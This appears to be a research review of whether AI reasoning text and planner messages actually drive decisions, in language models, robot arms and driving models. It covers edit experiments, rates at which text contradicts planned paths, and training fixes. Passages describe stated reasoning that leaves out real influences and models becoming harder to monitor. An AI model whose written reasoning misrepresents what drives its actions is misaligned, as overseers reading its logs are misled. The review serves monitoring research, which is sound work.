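In the chemistry task, a model grades a student's answer. It marks six to eight statements, each worth some points, as true or false, and then gives a total score. Suppose it marks three statements as true, worth 2, 3 and 1 points, and gives a score of 6. The experimenters change the 3-point statement to false and ask for the score again. The checklist now adds up to 3, so a model that still gives 6 is not using it.

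Call the model's text *m*, its decision *y* and the fixed rule *C*, and write *m*′ and *y*′ for the edited text and the new decision. The team measured two things:

- agreement before the edit: the share of cases where *C*(*m*) = *y*;
- agreement before and after: the share where *C*(*m*) = *y* and also *C*(*m*′) = *y*′.

The figures below are averages over all twelve models.

| Task | What the model writes first | Agreement before | Agreement before and after |
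|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | A checklist worth points | 63% | 46% |
| Checking factual claims | Yes-or-no answers to smaller questions | 70% | 46% |
| Checking statements against a table | A database query | 29% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Each variable's value, step by step | 46% | 23% |

Someone with only a log could measure only the agreement before the edit. On the program task, the model also followed the edit in only half of the cases that showed this agreement.

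Larger models did not consistently follow the edited text better. In the Qwen family, the new score matched the edited chemistry checklist 26% of the time for the smallest model and 86% for the 32-billion-parameter model. On the program task, the same two models followed the edited text 26% and 27% of the time, and the largest Qwen model did so 17% of the time. The tasks probably differ because a chemistry grade has to be added up from the checklist, whereas a model that is good at code can work out a program's output from the program itself, which was still in the prompt.

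Models were also generally more likely to follow an edit that put an error into correct text than one that corrected wrong text. For a robot, this would mean that an operator who corrects a false message can't assume the decision will change. The comparison is slightly uneven, though, because the team could only correct text that the model had got wrong, and those cases were probably harder.

The team tried three remedies. The simplest was to tell the model that the structured text was its most reliable evidence, even where the text contradicted common sense. For Qwen-3 8B, this instruction raised agreement before and after the edit from 52% to 63% on chemistry but lowered it from 31% to 21% on factual claims.

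Training helped more. The team trained two models to favour responses that followed the edited text over responses that kept the old decision. Qwen-3 8B rose from 52% to 73% on chemistry. On factual claims, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its agreement before the edit rose from 72% to 93%, but its agreement both before and after the edit stayed at about 30%. A developer who checked only whether the unedited text matched the decision would have thought the training had worked.

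In the third remedy, the model passed its checklist or query to an external tool, which applied the rule, and the tool's output counted as the decision. In most cases the difference between the two measures fell below 3 percentage points. The model no longer had to do the arithmetic, and the part that made the decision could no longer consult the original question. Somov and colleagues think that difficulty in applying the rule explains much of the original failure, but that on the program task the stronger models were bypassing the text. Because the tool addressed both problems at once, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

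All the models were freely downloadable and had any built-in reasoning mode switched off, so current commercial models might do better or worse. A robot's instruction also rarely has exactly one correct consequence. For example, a robot can pick up a tomato in many ways.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

The main argument for trusting reasoning text is that models need it to solve hard tasks. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each word, which limits how many steps of a calculation it can do in sequence. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, describes a component that reads "Step 4" to produce "Step 5", using the text as external memory. According to this argument, a reader can see the intermediate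 results because the model has nowhere else to keep them.

If the argument is right, mistakes in the text should do more damage as tasks get harder. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this on three fairly small models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted the steps after it and made the model continue from there.

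With Gemma-2-9B, the mistake led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school maths problems, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on difficult reasoning tasks. Changing a number in hard multi-step arithmetic led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. A Llama model showed the same pattern. A DeepSeek model trained specifically for reasoning was much less affected, with a highest rate of 16.8%, perhaps because it had learned to check its working.

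The 44% rate for the difficult tasks, which came from automatic labels, is probably too high. People who checked a random sample by hand found a rate of 24%. They found lower rates for the exam questions (15%) and the school maths (0%), so the trend was the same.

These results partly support the argument. Text matters more on hard tasks, but Gemma still reached the right answer more often than not across the difficult reasoning tasks overall, despite the inserted mistake. Jia and Mu see a problem for anyone who monitors a model live, since the text reveals little on easy tasks, and on hard tasks the model may act on a mistake before anyone can stop it. Being too late to stop the model matters less to someone who reads a log afterwards, and it helps that reader if the mistake in the text led to the mistake in the action.

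How hard a task is also depends on the model, and the newest models need to write less. Davies and Bearman report OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without written reasoning "is greatly expanded". They also cite press reports that its design lets it do more reasoning internally, which OpenAI has not fully confirmed. According to the same review, Google DeepMind has described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning is still readable. A planner built on a newer model might therefore write text that looks the same as an older planner's but has less effect on its decisions.

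Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, the text may be incomplete. *Opening the Black Box* reports that models often run several lines of reasoning in parallel, including shortcuts, while they write out the steps. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) accepts that writing lets a model do more steps in sequence, but cites experiments in which a model's internal state indicated whether its answer was correct before the model had fully put this into words. The need to write also applies to calculations, not preferences. A planner might have to write out the order in which to pack a suitcase, but it could favour the left hand without mentioning it.

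Many robot instructions don't need written reasoning. If someone asks for a tomato and there is one tomato on the table, a planner can produce "pick up the tomato" straight away. The argument should apply better to long plans, such as the London suitcase, than to single steps.

### From reasoning text to messages

In all these experiments, a single model wrote the text and then read it back. Jia and Mu say their test resembles, among other situations, a main agent reading a sub-agent's reasoning, because in both a model receives a wrong step that it didn't write. They didn't test that situation, and a model may treat another model's text differently from its own.

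Messages are more likely to affect the action than reasoning text is, because a separate module receives only the words. A model that reads back its own reasoning also has the internal values it computed while reading the question and writing the text. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct length, 13, a few lines later without mentioning the change. If that model had sent "the longest side is 16" to a second model with no other information about the triangle, the second model would have used 16.

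The same would apply to a robot. Suppose a planner's internal state favours the cupboard on the left, but its message names the one on the right. A controller with no camera or other source of information would go to the cupboard on the right. The planner's hidden computation can affect the movement only through the message, so the log would show exactly what the controller received from the planner.

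As with the rain jacket, though, the log wouldn't show why the planner chose that cupboard. Splitting the work between two models doesn't make the sender's reasons more likely to appear in the text, and the hint experiments suggest that a model's final output leaves out much of what influences it. If the planner chose the left cupboard because a user said "I think the cups are on the left", it might send only "open the left cupboard". A developer who also stored the planner's reasoning text would be more likely to find the user's remark, though in the hint experiments even the reasoning text sometimes left out the cause.

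Messages can also affect decisions for longer than the reasoning behind a single exam answer does. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verify Before You Commit* that software agents store their reasoning and reuse it in later steps, so one unsupported claim can spread through a long task. They call a step unfaithful if the available evidence doesn't support it, which is closer to what this report calls ungrounded. A robot that stored "the drawer is empty" without looking inside might skip that drawer for the rest of the day, and the unsupported message would then be a real cause of what the robot did.

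Most controllers, however, also have a camera. The large Qwen models were in a similar position on the program task, because they received an edited text but could still work from the original program. If the Qwen results carry over to controllers, a more capable controller could be more likely to act on its camera images than on the message.

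## If the text is changed, does the robot's movement change?

Researchers have tested this on simulated robot arms, simulated cars and a few real robots by editing the text, keeping the camera images and everything else the same, and comparing the movements. The movement usually changes, but often by less than a reader of the text would expect, and sometimes in a way unrelated to the new text's meaning. Almost all of these experiments edit either the reasoning text inside a single VLA or the instruction a person gives it. Very few edit a message from a separate planner.

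### Swapping the names of objects

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) edited both kinds of text in one model, DeepThinkVLA. The model receives a camera image and an instruction such as "turn on the stove". It writes a few sentences of reasoning about the scene and the next step, outputs ten small movements, then repeats the process with a new image. It computes each set of movements from the image, the instruction and its reasoning text.

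The team used LIBERO-Goal, ten LIBERO tasks that share a scene and differ only in the goal, so the image doesn't reveal which task the user wants.

A program replaced each object's name with another name from a fixed list and left the other words unchanged, so "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". The team ran 600 attempts for each combination of texts. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed the original task.

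| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the model as usual | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | Written by the model from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Correct text put back | 59.3% |

To put the correct text back, the team first ran the model with the correct instruction, kept its reasoning text and threw away its movements. They then ran it again with the wrong instruction and the saved text, repeating both steps every time the model looked at the scene. The correct goal could reach the movements only through the reasoning text, and all ten tasks improved. If the text had merely repeated what was in the camera image, replacing it would have made no difference.

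The wrong instruction had cost 85.8 percentage points, and the correct reasoning text recovered 47.8 of them:

(59.3 − 11.5) / (97.3 − 11.5) = 47.8 / 85.8 ≈ 56%

Replacing the wrong reasoning text with a correct one recovered a little over half of the loss. This figure combines the effect of removing the wrong text with the effect of supplying the correct one. To separate them, the team would have to run the wrong instruction with no reasoning text. The model's habits alone are enough for some tasks. For example, the robot put the bowl on the plate in 48.3% of attempts even when both the instruction and the reasoning text were wrong.

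The robot completed the correct task in 76.5% of attempts even though the text named the wrong objects at every step, which makes it hard to use reasoning text as a record of the robot's decisions. Trinh and colleagues looked closely at five of these attempts, in which the task was to turn on the stove. In three, the altered text mentioned a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the text mentioned cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot moved toward it. Five attempts are too few to establish a rule, but the model may follow its reasoning text when the text fits the scene and otherwise rely on the instruction.

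### Why the forecast failed

Before running the test with the restored text, the team predicted that success would be 5 to 15 points below normal, because they expected the reasoning text to be almost the only thing that determined which object the robot went for. Success was 38.0 points below normal.

The main problem with this forecast is probably that the instruction affects the movement in two ways. It shapes the reasoning text, and the model also uses it directly when it computes the movements. Restoring the reasoning text corrects the first effect, but the model still uses the wrong instruction directly. Someone reading only the reasoning text would not see this direct effect.

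Trinh and colleagues mention two other factors that may have contributed. The model may have performed worse simply because its two texts contradicted each other, which rarely happens in normal use. Inserting text also duplicated the markers at the start and end of the reasoning, which might have disrupted the model. When the team reinserted the model's own text at one moment in one task, the first movement changed only slightly, but they didn't measure the effect over whole tasks. The duplicated markers contain no information about the goal, so they can't explain why success rose, though they could have changed the size of the rise.

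The 56% average also hides large differences between tasks, so a developer couldn't apply it to a particular action. With the correct reasoning text restored, success at turning on the stove rose from 3.3% to 90.0%, close to normal, while success at putting the wine bottle on the rack rose from zero to only 10.0%.

Swapping names in the instruction alone lowered the score by 38.0 points, and swapping them in the reasoning text alone lowered it by 20.8. This suggests that the instruction had more influence, but ten tasks were too few to test the difference properly. In other models, the reasoning text may have more influence. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment on a model called GraspVLA, in which the reasoning text and the instruction belonged to different tasks. The robot completed the task in the reasoning text 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction.

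### Where the scene already fixes the task

The team had earlier swapped the names in DeepThinkVLA's reasoning text on all four groups of LIBERO tasks, while leaving the instruction correct. The effect was much smaller on the other three groups than on LIBERO-Goal.

| Group | What language has to settle | Fall in success |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The whole goal | 19.3 points |
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move | 6.2 points |
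| Long | Very little, since nearly every scene has only one task | 4.7 points |
| Object | Which object to put in the basket | 3.2 points |

The figure for LIBERO-Goal differs slightly from the later 20.8 because the team had to rebuild the software in between.

In the Object group, language is supposed to determine which object the robot picks up. But each of the ten tasks has its own scene, so a model can learn during training that one scene goes with the salad dressing and another with the soup. The image then provides most of the information in the text, which is the situation that the inequality in *APT* describes.

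### A different result from the same model

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) also edited DeepThinkVLA's reasoning text and found almost no effect on success. They ran the same 100 attempts with each kind of text, using a harder version of the LIBERO tasks with extra objects and altered textures and lighting. The instruction was correct throughout.

| Reasoning text | Success |
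|---|---|
| The model's own | 86% |
| Corrected to match the scene | 89% |
| Wrong objects | 87% |
| Opposite action, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though with 100 attempts the team could only rule out effects larger than about ten points. Still, the robot did about as well with gibberish as with an accurate description of the scene, which suggests it wasn't using much of what the description said.

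The text had some influence on the motors. In 18.6% to 26.7% of the edited steps, the gripper command differed from the one in the original run. But reversing the stated action changed the command less often (18.8%) than gibberish did (22.2%), even though the reversal is the edit most directly related to what the gripper should do.

In a larger test, Karnik and colleagues trained a second model to detect when the reasoning was going wrong and steer DeepThinkVLA's word choices as it wrote. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%. Over 1,509 attempts, the robot's success rate stayed about the same, going from 78.9% to 78.3%. The new text turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

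The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Trinh and colleagues' most striking result, the instruction was wrong and only the reasoning text contained the right goal. Karnik and colleagues always kept the correct instruction, so the model could still get the goal from there. The fair comparison is with Trinh and colleagues' test that swapped names but kept the instruction correct, which lowered the success rate by about 8 points on average across the four LIBERO groups. In Karnik and colleagues' data, the likely effect of wrong objects is between a 5-point fall and a 7-point rise. If their 100 attempts were spread over all four groups, a modest disagreement remains, which different ways of editing the text might explain.

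The results suggest that DeepThinkVLA's reasoning text can determine which object the robot goes for when nothing else specifies the object. Details in the text about what the gripper is doing seem to affect the movement much less.

### When people correct the text

The earliest well-known test of this kind used a real robot arm. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a VLA to write a plan, the current subtask, a short movement such as "move left" and the positions of objects before each action. The robot succeeded 32% of the time on the three hardest sets of tasks. The team then let a person interrupt each attempt once with a remark such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning text to fit the remark, and the robot used the new text for the next five steps. The success rate rose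 to 80%.

This is good evidence that the text can steer the arm. But the person also contributed knowledge the robot lacked and chose when to step in, and timing matters for a correction like "release the mushroom now!". The team didn't try a misleading correction, so the 48-point gain measures how useful the intervention was, not what share of ordinary movements depend on the text. Two VLAs that write no reasoning text gained less when the team added similar corrections to their instructions.

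Zawalski and colleagues recommend reading the model's reasoning to find mistakes, such as a hammer labelled as a screwdriver, but they warn that the model could write a plan and then produce an action that doesn't follow it.

### Text learned by imitation

A model may learn to write sensible reasoning without learning to use it. Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) first trained their DeepThinkVLA model to imitate written examples of reasoning together with the right movements. They then tested it in simulation with changed limits on the robot's joints. Its success rate fell by 32.0 points, compared with 31.6 for π0-FAST, a similar model that writes no reasoning, so the reasoning text gave no visible protection against the change.

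Next, the team trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the robot completed the task. The fall shrank to 24.4 points, 7.6 points less than with imitation alone. When they hid the reasoning text from this version, the fall was 27.7 points, so the text accounted for 3.3 points of the improvement, less than half. The other 4.3 points remained without the text, so they must have come from other things the model learned.

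Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning learned only by imitation plays no part in adapting to the new conditions. This conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence, because two models can lose the same amount of performance for different reasons. Hiding the text from the version trained only by imitation would have been a more direct test.

A smaller model, CoTinyVLA (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), seems far more dependent on its text. It writes one plan at the start of a task and refers back to it throughout. Replacing that plan with an empty or contradictory one lowered its success rate by 40 to 45 points. Yet a separately trained version that never wrote a plan did only 1.3 points worse than the full model on one group of tasks, so the plan is evidently not essential for those tasks. A model trained to expect a plan may do badly without one partly because the input is unfamiliar.

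### Measuring how far the movement shifts

Counting successes misses small changes in movement. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, use a finer measure, which they call *action faithfulness*. They let a model write only the first *i* parts of its reasoning, force it to output a movement *A*ᵢ, and compare that with the movement *A* that it outputs after the complete text:

AFᵢ = ‖*A*ᵢ − *A*‖₁

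The bars mean the differences between matching numbers in the two commands, ignoring signs, are added up. Suppose the complete reasoning leads to a command of 0.30 forward and 0.10 left, and the shortened reasoning leads to 0.10 forward and 0.15 left. The score is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. A score near zero means that the missing text would have made little difference. This measure uses the same idea as Lanham and colleagues' test of cutting a language model's reasoning short, except that a movement can change by degrees.

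Duan and colleagues averaged the score over 1,000 steps of LIBERO tasks, using models of the kind that Zawalski and colleagues had developed. The score was low when they removed all the reasoning, so the models were already close to their final movement before writing anything. Duan and colleagues think this is because the models were developed from OpenVLA, which moves without reasoning text. Cutting the reasoning off partway changed the movement more than removing all of it, which makes a high score hard to interpret. The missing sentences might have mattered, or the models might have reacted to the text stopping in an odd place.

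The score also measures only the size of a change in movement, so a robot that turns left because the text contains "left" can score the same as one that jerks at random whenever the text changes.

### Cars that brake for the wrong words

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserted reasoning text into two types of driving model in a simulator. As a control, the study also inserted each model's own text in the same way, and the predicted path did not change at all in any of the 24 experiments.

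With Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from Nvidia, the car responded to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian made the car brake, and after 5.9 seconds it was 14.9 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. With text about a stopped car, the gap was 20.1 metres.

With ORION, the team took text from a moment when the car had braked and inserted it at every step of another drive. The text shortened the predicted path in 81.9% of steps. Shuffling its words into nonsense still shortened the path in 81.4% of steps. Replacing the whole text with the word "depicts", repeated over and over, shortened the path in 90.4% of steps, and by nearly twice as much.

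ORION's movement therefore depends on its text, but not on what the text means. Someone who read "slow down for the car ahead" and watched the car slow down would be wrong to think the meaning of those words caused it. ORION's text also agreed with its driving more often than Alpamayo's did, so a check that only compared text with driving would have wrongly picked ORION as the more faithful model. An experiment that edits text needs scrambled text as a control, or researchers may mistake this kind of sensitivity for understanding.

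Even Alpamayo's driving did not always depend on its text. Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles on the road and repeatedly inserted text describing the road as clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, and one in the middle of the road in three out of four. When a stopped vehicle filled the lane, the car stopped every time despite the text. So whether the camera image overrides the text can depend on how prominent an object is, which a reader couldn't judge from the text alone. Because Alpamayo was trained on real roads and the simulator's images were unfamiliar to it, the team expect the text to matter less in normal use.

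Karnik and colleagues found that correcting the same model's reasoning can improve its driving. In one scene, Alpamayo's text referred to a green light for traffic going straight, but the car's lane had a yellow left-turn arrow. When they replaced this with text about stopping for the arrow, the car slowed down. Steering the reasoning towards correct statements also reduced the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7% on 300 difficult drives. Over all 888 drives, the reduction was less than one percentage point and not statistically significant.

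### Blank, nonsensical and reworded instructions

Editing the instruction is closer to editing a planner's message, because both enter the controller in the same place. The tests by Fang and colleagues showed that some controllers complete most LIBERO tasks with no instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", and the robot made nearly the same movement as before. With the salad dressing gone from the scene, the robot reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing.

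Rewording is a more ambiguous test, because a robot that understands the new wording should behave as before. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that altered instructions barely affected OpenVLA-OFT's overall performance. They considered three explanations: the model understood the new wording, it matched a few keywords, or it hardly used the instruction. They thought keyword matching was unlikely, because success stayed high even when they replaced the keywords with everyday descriptions.

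Breaking the results down by group helps to choose between the other two. The table below uses figures that Lee and colleagues collected. Each cell gives the success rate with the original instructions, then with the reworded ones. The two rates come from separate test runs, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% → 80.5% | 98.4% → 99.0% | 97.9% → 53.2% | 94.5% → 87.0% |
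| RIPT-VLA | 98.6% → 99.7% | 98.6% → 80.8% | 99.0% → 45.4% | 93.8% → 88.3% |
| UniVLA | 96.5% → 83.9% | 96.8% → 86.9% | 95.6% → 45.6% | 92.0% → 64.2% |
| π0 | 96.8% → 58.8% | 98.8% → 70.0% | 95.8% → 39.3% | 85.2% → 68.4% |
| CoTinyVLA | 99.4% → 96.4% | 100.0% → 89.8% | 98.6% → 83.7% | 92.0% → 68.9% |

With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT's success fell by almost half on the Goal tasks, the one group where the scene gives no clue to the task, but didn't fall at all on the Object tasks. Much of its apparent skill with new wording therefore probably comes from ignoring the wording. The first four models all do worst on reworded Goal instructions. CoTinyVLA, which Lee and colleagues trained on 20 rewordings of every instruction, does much better on them, so this weakness isn't inevitable.

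Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested two newer models, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. They changed the instructions at 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO tasks and measured the effect on the part of each model that generates movement. Both models reacted strongly to blank instructions and most strongly to reversed directions, such as "left" changed to "right". They reacted comparatively little to more general words, such as "fruit" for "apple", and to the names of objects that weren't in the scene. Because Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original recording, their results show that the language affected the movement, but not whether the model interpreted it correctly. The recordings came from LIBERO's Long group, where the scene nearly always determines the task, which may explain why naming a missing object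 made so little difference.

### Contradictory and more detailed instructions

When an altered instruction does change the robot's behaviour, the robot may do something that nobody asked for. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that altered instructions on Goal tasks led a controller to perform other tasks from its training, even when these didn't satisfy the request. The researchers could identify the task it would perform from the model's internal state in 34 of 45 cases, while the wording of the instruction matched the task in 22. When the wording and the task differed, the message still caused the action, but a reader who took it literally would expect a different one.

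*LA4VLA* (2026) describes how a controller can seem to follow opposite instructions without relying on them. When each instruction came with its usual camera image, the controller produced clearly different movements in the right directions. When the researchers replaced that image with another from the same scene, or removed it, the movements for opposite instructions were no longer clearly different. Much of the apparent response to the instructions had come from the images. *Language2Drive* (2026) reports a similar weakness in driving models. Some pairs of opposite instructions produced only small differences in the car's path, and for many requests that a model carried out successfully, it failed to carry out the opposite.

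Instructions about how to do a task seem to have even less effect than instructions about what to do. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) tested added details such as where to grasp an object or which path to take. Sending these details while the robot was working generally didn't raise its success rate, and the rate fell substantially when they were sent often. This is probably because training instructions mostly identify the task, so the models are trained on few examples that connect finer details to movement.

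### What this means for a planner's messages

Suppose a log contains the message "pick up the cup", and the robot picked up the cup. If the robot could sensibly have picked up several things, the instruction experiments give some reason to think that the message mattered. In Trinh and colleagues' test, which also offered several sensible choices, changing the instruction and letting the model reason from it cut success from 97.3% to 11.5%. If the cup was the only object on the table, the robot might well have picked it up even if the message had been blank.

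The same holds within a single task. A planner often sends a series of short messages as the scene changes. When the table is still full, the image leaves many options open. Once the robot is holding a plate above an open dishwasher, the next message is almost predictable from the image, and the controller could continue from learned patterns without using the message. The messages sent when the robot had several options are therefore probably the most reliable evidence of why it moved as it did. Messages about how to make a movement, such as "grasp it by the handle", are weaker evidence, even if the robot did grasp the handle.

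A controller that ignores a blank or absurd instruction may still use a sensible one. Blank text shows what the controller does by default, which may be the same as what the planner would have told it to do. A better test would replace the instruction with one for a different task that the robot could do in the same scene, as in the earlier example of the tomato and the cup. Most of the experiments measure only whether the robot completed the original task. In Trinh and colleagues' study, many of the altered instructions were impossible to follow because the new object wasn't in the scene.

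LIBERO may also understate how much controllers would use language when paired with a planner. Its four groups contain only 40 basic instructions, each for a whole task, so a model can learn them almost as labels. Training a controller on many short commands in the same scene makes the words more useful for choosing its movements.

*Yell At Your Robot* (2024), an older experiment, did test a robot with separate high-level and low-level models. People watched the robot work and corrected it aloud, for example with "move to the left" when it was about to miss its grasp. Success at the various stages improved by 25% to 50% in bag packing and by 15% to 25% in plate cleaning. Unlike in the 2026 tests, a remark about the manner of a movement did help. The low-level model could evidently act on short spoken commands that arrived in the middle of a task, which is how a planner's messages would reach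 it. But as in Zawalski and colleagues' experiment, people stepped in when the robot was going wrong, which is when new words are most likely to change what it does. We can't tell from these gains how often the robot would have moved the same way without the routine messages that make up most of a log.

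## How often does the text contradict the movement, and can training or checking reduce it?

A developer can compare a robot's recorded text and movements without editing either. Agreement doesn't show that the text affected the movement, but a contradiction would have misled anyone who trusted the text. Most published counts of contradictions come from driving models, because a planned path is a list of future positions that researchers can measure. Nearly all of these counts compare text and movement from a single model, not messages between separate modules.

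### Counting the contradictions

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5, the Nvidia model that braked for an inserted pedestrian. Each output has a short piece of reasoning and a planned path for the next 6.4 seconds. Before comparing the reasoning with the path, they checked the reasoning itself and rejected 50 of the 150 texts. Of those, 43 contained something the camera images didn't support, such as a "lead vehicle" that was in the next lane. The model did better on routine driving. Of the texts about keeping to the lane, 61 of 75 passed, compared with 16 of 42 about changing lanes.

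The team then compared each of the 100 remaining texts with its path, and in 26 cases the path didn't carry out the manoeuvre in the text. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A contradiction is therefore a useful warning sign, but a rough one, because most of the mismatched paths were harmless. The 26% isn't an estimate for ordinary driving, because the team chose scenes for variety. One person also labelled most of the outputs, which makes the figure less reliable.

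Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. In scenes where the model wrote that it would go left or right, they checked whether the planned path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched in 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance.

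The Alpamayo result probably overstates how often the text contradicts the movement. The model often describes small shifts within a lane, and a bend in the road can make the path end in the opposite direction. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the text described nudging left around a bin on a road that curved right. The car moved 1.5 metres to the left relative to the centre of the lane, as the text described, but its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of where it had been pointing. A test based on the end of the path would count this as a contradiction.

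AutoVLA's high score may overstate its faithfulness for a different reason. The model also receives a driving instruction, which could produce both the text and the path. When Manalu and colleagues edited the model's reasoning, removing the text moved the path more than reversing its meaning did. ORION's driving also often matched its text without depending on the text's meaning.

The highest contradiction rate is for MindDrive, a model that writes a decision about speed before it plans a path. In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) sorted its planned paths into stopping, slowing down, keeping speed and speeding up. The text and the path fell into different categories on 83.5% of frames. Some of these mismatches come from how the categories are defined. MindDrive can choose phrases about maintaining a moderate speed, which the team treat as keeping speed. If it chose one for a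 car pulling away from a junction and settling at a moderate speed, the text and the path would be counted as contradictory. When the team checked only whether the text and the path agreed about yielding (stopping or slowing down), the contradiction rate was 19.8%.

| Model | What had to match | Contradictions | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | The whole manoeuvre | 26 of 100 texts | Yu and colleagues |
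| Alpamayo 1.5 | Left or right | 84 of 155 scenes | Manalu and colleagues |
| AutoVLA | Left or right | 15 of 202 scenes | Manalu and colleagues |
| MindDrive | Four kinds of speed change | 83.5% of frames | Zhang and colleagues |
| MindDrive | Yielding or not | 19.8% of frames | Zhang and colleagues |
| ORION | Yielding or not | 23.8% of frames | Zhang and colleagues |

These rates vary so much with the definition of a match that no single figure can represent the rate of contradiction. But even under the more forgiving tests, three of the four models have a problem in about a fifth to a quarter of cases. The consequences can be serious. In one simulated drive, MindDrive's text was about maintaining a slow or moderate speed in all five frames that Zhang and colleagues print, but its planned path accelerated. The car hit a pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the last frame.

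When the text and the path disagree, the text is often the part that is wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared both with an expert driver's movement on recorded drives, and found that MindDrive's text was wrong in 71% of the conflicts and its path in 13%. The training data may be part of the cause. The team had a VLM check a sample of the dataset's original sentences from the validation recordings, and it flagged 62.5% as contradicting the car's movement. The VLM was too strict, since it also flagged 26.7% of the team's replacement sentences, which a fixed rule had derived directly from the movement. Even so, if the sentences in the training recordings are similar, MindDrive learned from many examples in which the text didn't match the driving.

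### Better driving without better reasoning

Foutter and colleagues tested whether these contradictions disappear as models learn to drive better. On 200 driving scenes, they compared two versions of Alpamayo, one trained only by imitation and one trained further with reinforcement learning. An annotator looked at the camera image and both versions' reasoning, and judged whether the two differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The team then checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

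After reinforcement learning, the car's sideways position improved most reliably in scenes where the reasoning had also improved. But the path often improved when the reasoning hadn't changed, and sometimes when it had got worse, so the training must have improved some paths without improving the reasoning. This doesn't show that the text had no effect on the path. A person judged whether the reasoning had improved by comparing short texts, and others might judge differently.

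According to Yu and colleagues, the training method in Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) already included a reward for agreement between the reasoning and the path. Nvidia was therefore aware of the problem, but Yu and colleagues still found mismatches in Alpamayo 1.5, a model from the same family.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions about causes, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the green light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered these questions well were no more likely to predict accurate paths. A comparison between models can't show whether any one model's answer matches its path in the same scene, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't take good explanations as a sign of good driving, or good driving as a sign of good explanations.

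### A critic that checks five links

Foutter and colleagues tried to remove the contradictions from their own driving model through training. Their definition of behavioural faithfulness has five links connecting the camera image, the scene description, the justification, the decision and the path, and they rewarded the model for agreement on these links. One link compares the path directly with the justification. If the justification is about braking for a fallen tree, a path that changes lanes at full speed fails this check even if it fits the decision.

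A second model, a critic called Pinocchio, estimates how likely each link is to be consistent. Its 40,000 training records were annotated recordings of human driving, the driving model's own outputs, and records that the team had deliberately spoiled, for example by swapping in a justification from another scene. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled every link in these records as consistent or inconsistent.

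Four people labelled 100 of these records to check Gemini's work. Leaving out ties, Gemini's judgments matched the majority's on 87% to 95% of records, depending on the link. The people also disagreed with one another, particularly about whether a description fitted the image, so on most links Gemini was about as reliable as one more person. It was weakest on the link between the description and the justification. For that link, Gemini was instructed to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the description, so a high score means that the justification fits the scene, even if it doesn't follow from the description.

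The critic matched Gemini's labels with a balanced accuracy of 87% on 250 new records, so the team used it as a reward. They took one model trained by imitation and ran reinforcement learning on it several times with different rewards. One version was rewarded only for an accurate path. Another was rewarded when a judge model found its output similar to a reference annotation. The version trained with the critic received separate rewards for an accurate path, for consistency on the five links and for correct formatting.

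The table gives results on about 20,000 scenes from German roads, after training on American ones. Except in the last row, the figures are percentages of outputs that Gemini judged consistent.

| | Imitation only | Path reward | Judge's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits the image | 48.0 | 51.7 | 76.9 | 69.2 |
| Justification fits the scene | 68.5 | 72.7 | 89.9 | 86.4 |
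| Decision fits the justification | 95.1 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Path fits the decision | 60.1 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 82.5 |
| Path fits the justification | 43.2 | 59.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| All five | 27.7 | 43.4 | 57.5 | 61.4 |
| Average path error | 6.12 m | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |

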